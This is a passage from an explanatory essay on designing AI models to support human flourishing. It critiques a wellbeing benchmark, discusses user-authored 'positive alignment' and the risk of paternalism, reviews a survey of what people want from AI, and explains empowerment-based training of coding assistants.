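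VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not as one of its domains. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a domain because spirituality is central to millions of lives and because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. The first reason supports helping religious users with their faith, but not marking an assistant down for saying too little about faith to everyone else. Gloo, a technology company that works largely with churches, directed the research, and another organization might have added political participation or time in nature.

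The marking scheme also leaves little room for exceptions. One question asks how people can tell whether they are isolating themselves too much. If Agnes asked this, a good adviser would first find out whether she wanted more company. The judges can give an answer one point for encouraging reflection and another for sensitivity to the user's background and circumstances, but up to twelve for mentioning and following the principles of the relevant dimension. An assistant that gave Agnes standard advice about making friends could therefore score better than one that recognized she was content.

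The benchmark does not test whether anyone's life goes better, either. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that this would require following people over time. They also acknowledge that models answer each question only once, with no chance to learn about the person in conversation, and that one of the judges came from the same company as the winning model.

### Who chooses the list

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support flourishing, including health, meaning and close relationships, but in a "user-authored" way that gives users more say. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that most work on AI safety aims to prevent harm, and that a system can be harmless without doing people much good. It compares this to psychology, which concentrated on mental illness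 for most of the twentieth century before more researchers began to study what makes lives go well.

Laukkonen and colleagues' main concern about their proposal is paternalism. A system could push people towards a narrow set of values that its designers had hidden in it, under the guise of help. They therefore distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that someone else imposes on them. Users might choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term plans. Leo, for example, could ask an assistant to remind him of his contract whenever he tried to order cigarettes.

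This works well for Leo, who knows what he wants to change. But if Martin is severely depressed, he might choose an assistant that leaves him alone. Nina might choose one that helps her obey her father, perhaps while he is watching. And users who never choose will get the company's default, so someone still has to decide what to assume about people in general.

Asking the public would not produce an agreed list either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI system should behave. Only 49% asked for truthfulness, the most popular value, and fewer than a quarter asked for most of the others. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some wanted the system to give unpopular views. People disagreed outright about how human a system should seem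 and how strictly it should limit what it says.

Like Pew's figures on what makes life meaningful, these percentages understate agreement. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness almost certainly still wouldn't want to be lied to. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, and they were describing a good assistant, not a good life. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. These limitations don't as easily explain the different meanings of truthfulness.

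### Increasing people's options

A designer can avoid choosing a list of values by training assistants to increase what people are able to do. Such an assistant would secure the conditions for other values, as Ruth does when she drives Martin to physiotherapy without knowing what he will do with a better hip.

Researchers call this ability empowerment and measure it by how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. If Martin can reach only his kitchen or the landing, his empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If treatment lets him reach eight places, it rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The calculation doesn't include where he wants to go.

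In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a practical way to train assistants on this principle and tested it in simple simulated worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

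To do this, they had a language model estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had already written. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.65, but adding the fourth reduces it to about 0.13. The assistant should therefore write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

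In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In separate tests on difficult problems, where another language model played the programmer, the success rate was almost three times as high as with an assistant trained only to imitate human code.

These are good results for a method that doesn't try to infer anyone's goals, though the human study was small and covered only programming. The method works there partly because people usually don't mind handing over predictable code. Elsewhere, people may care a great deal about predictable tasks. An assistant could easily predict what Martin writes in his daughter's birthday card every year, but he might still want to write it himself.

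Counting options also ignores how much a person values them. Eight places Martin doesn't want to visit would raise his empowerment as much as eight he loves. For Leo, a cigarette machine in the hall would add an option, while the deposit contract makes smoking more expensive. An assistant that considered only the next hour might advise him against signing, but one that looked twenty years ahead might recommend it because he could do more if he were healthy. The designer therefore has to decide how far ahead the assistant should look.

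The designer also has to decide whose options count. If an assistant helped Nina's father track her shifts and wages, he would have more control over what happened next, and she would have less.
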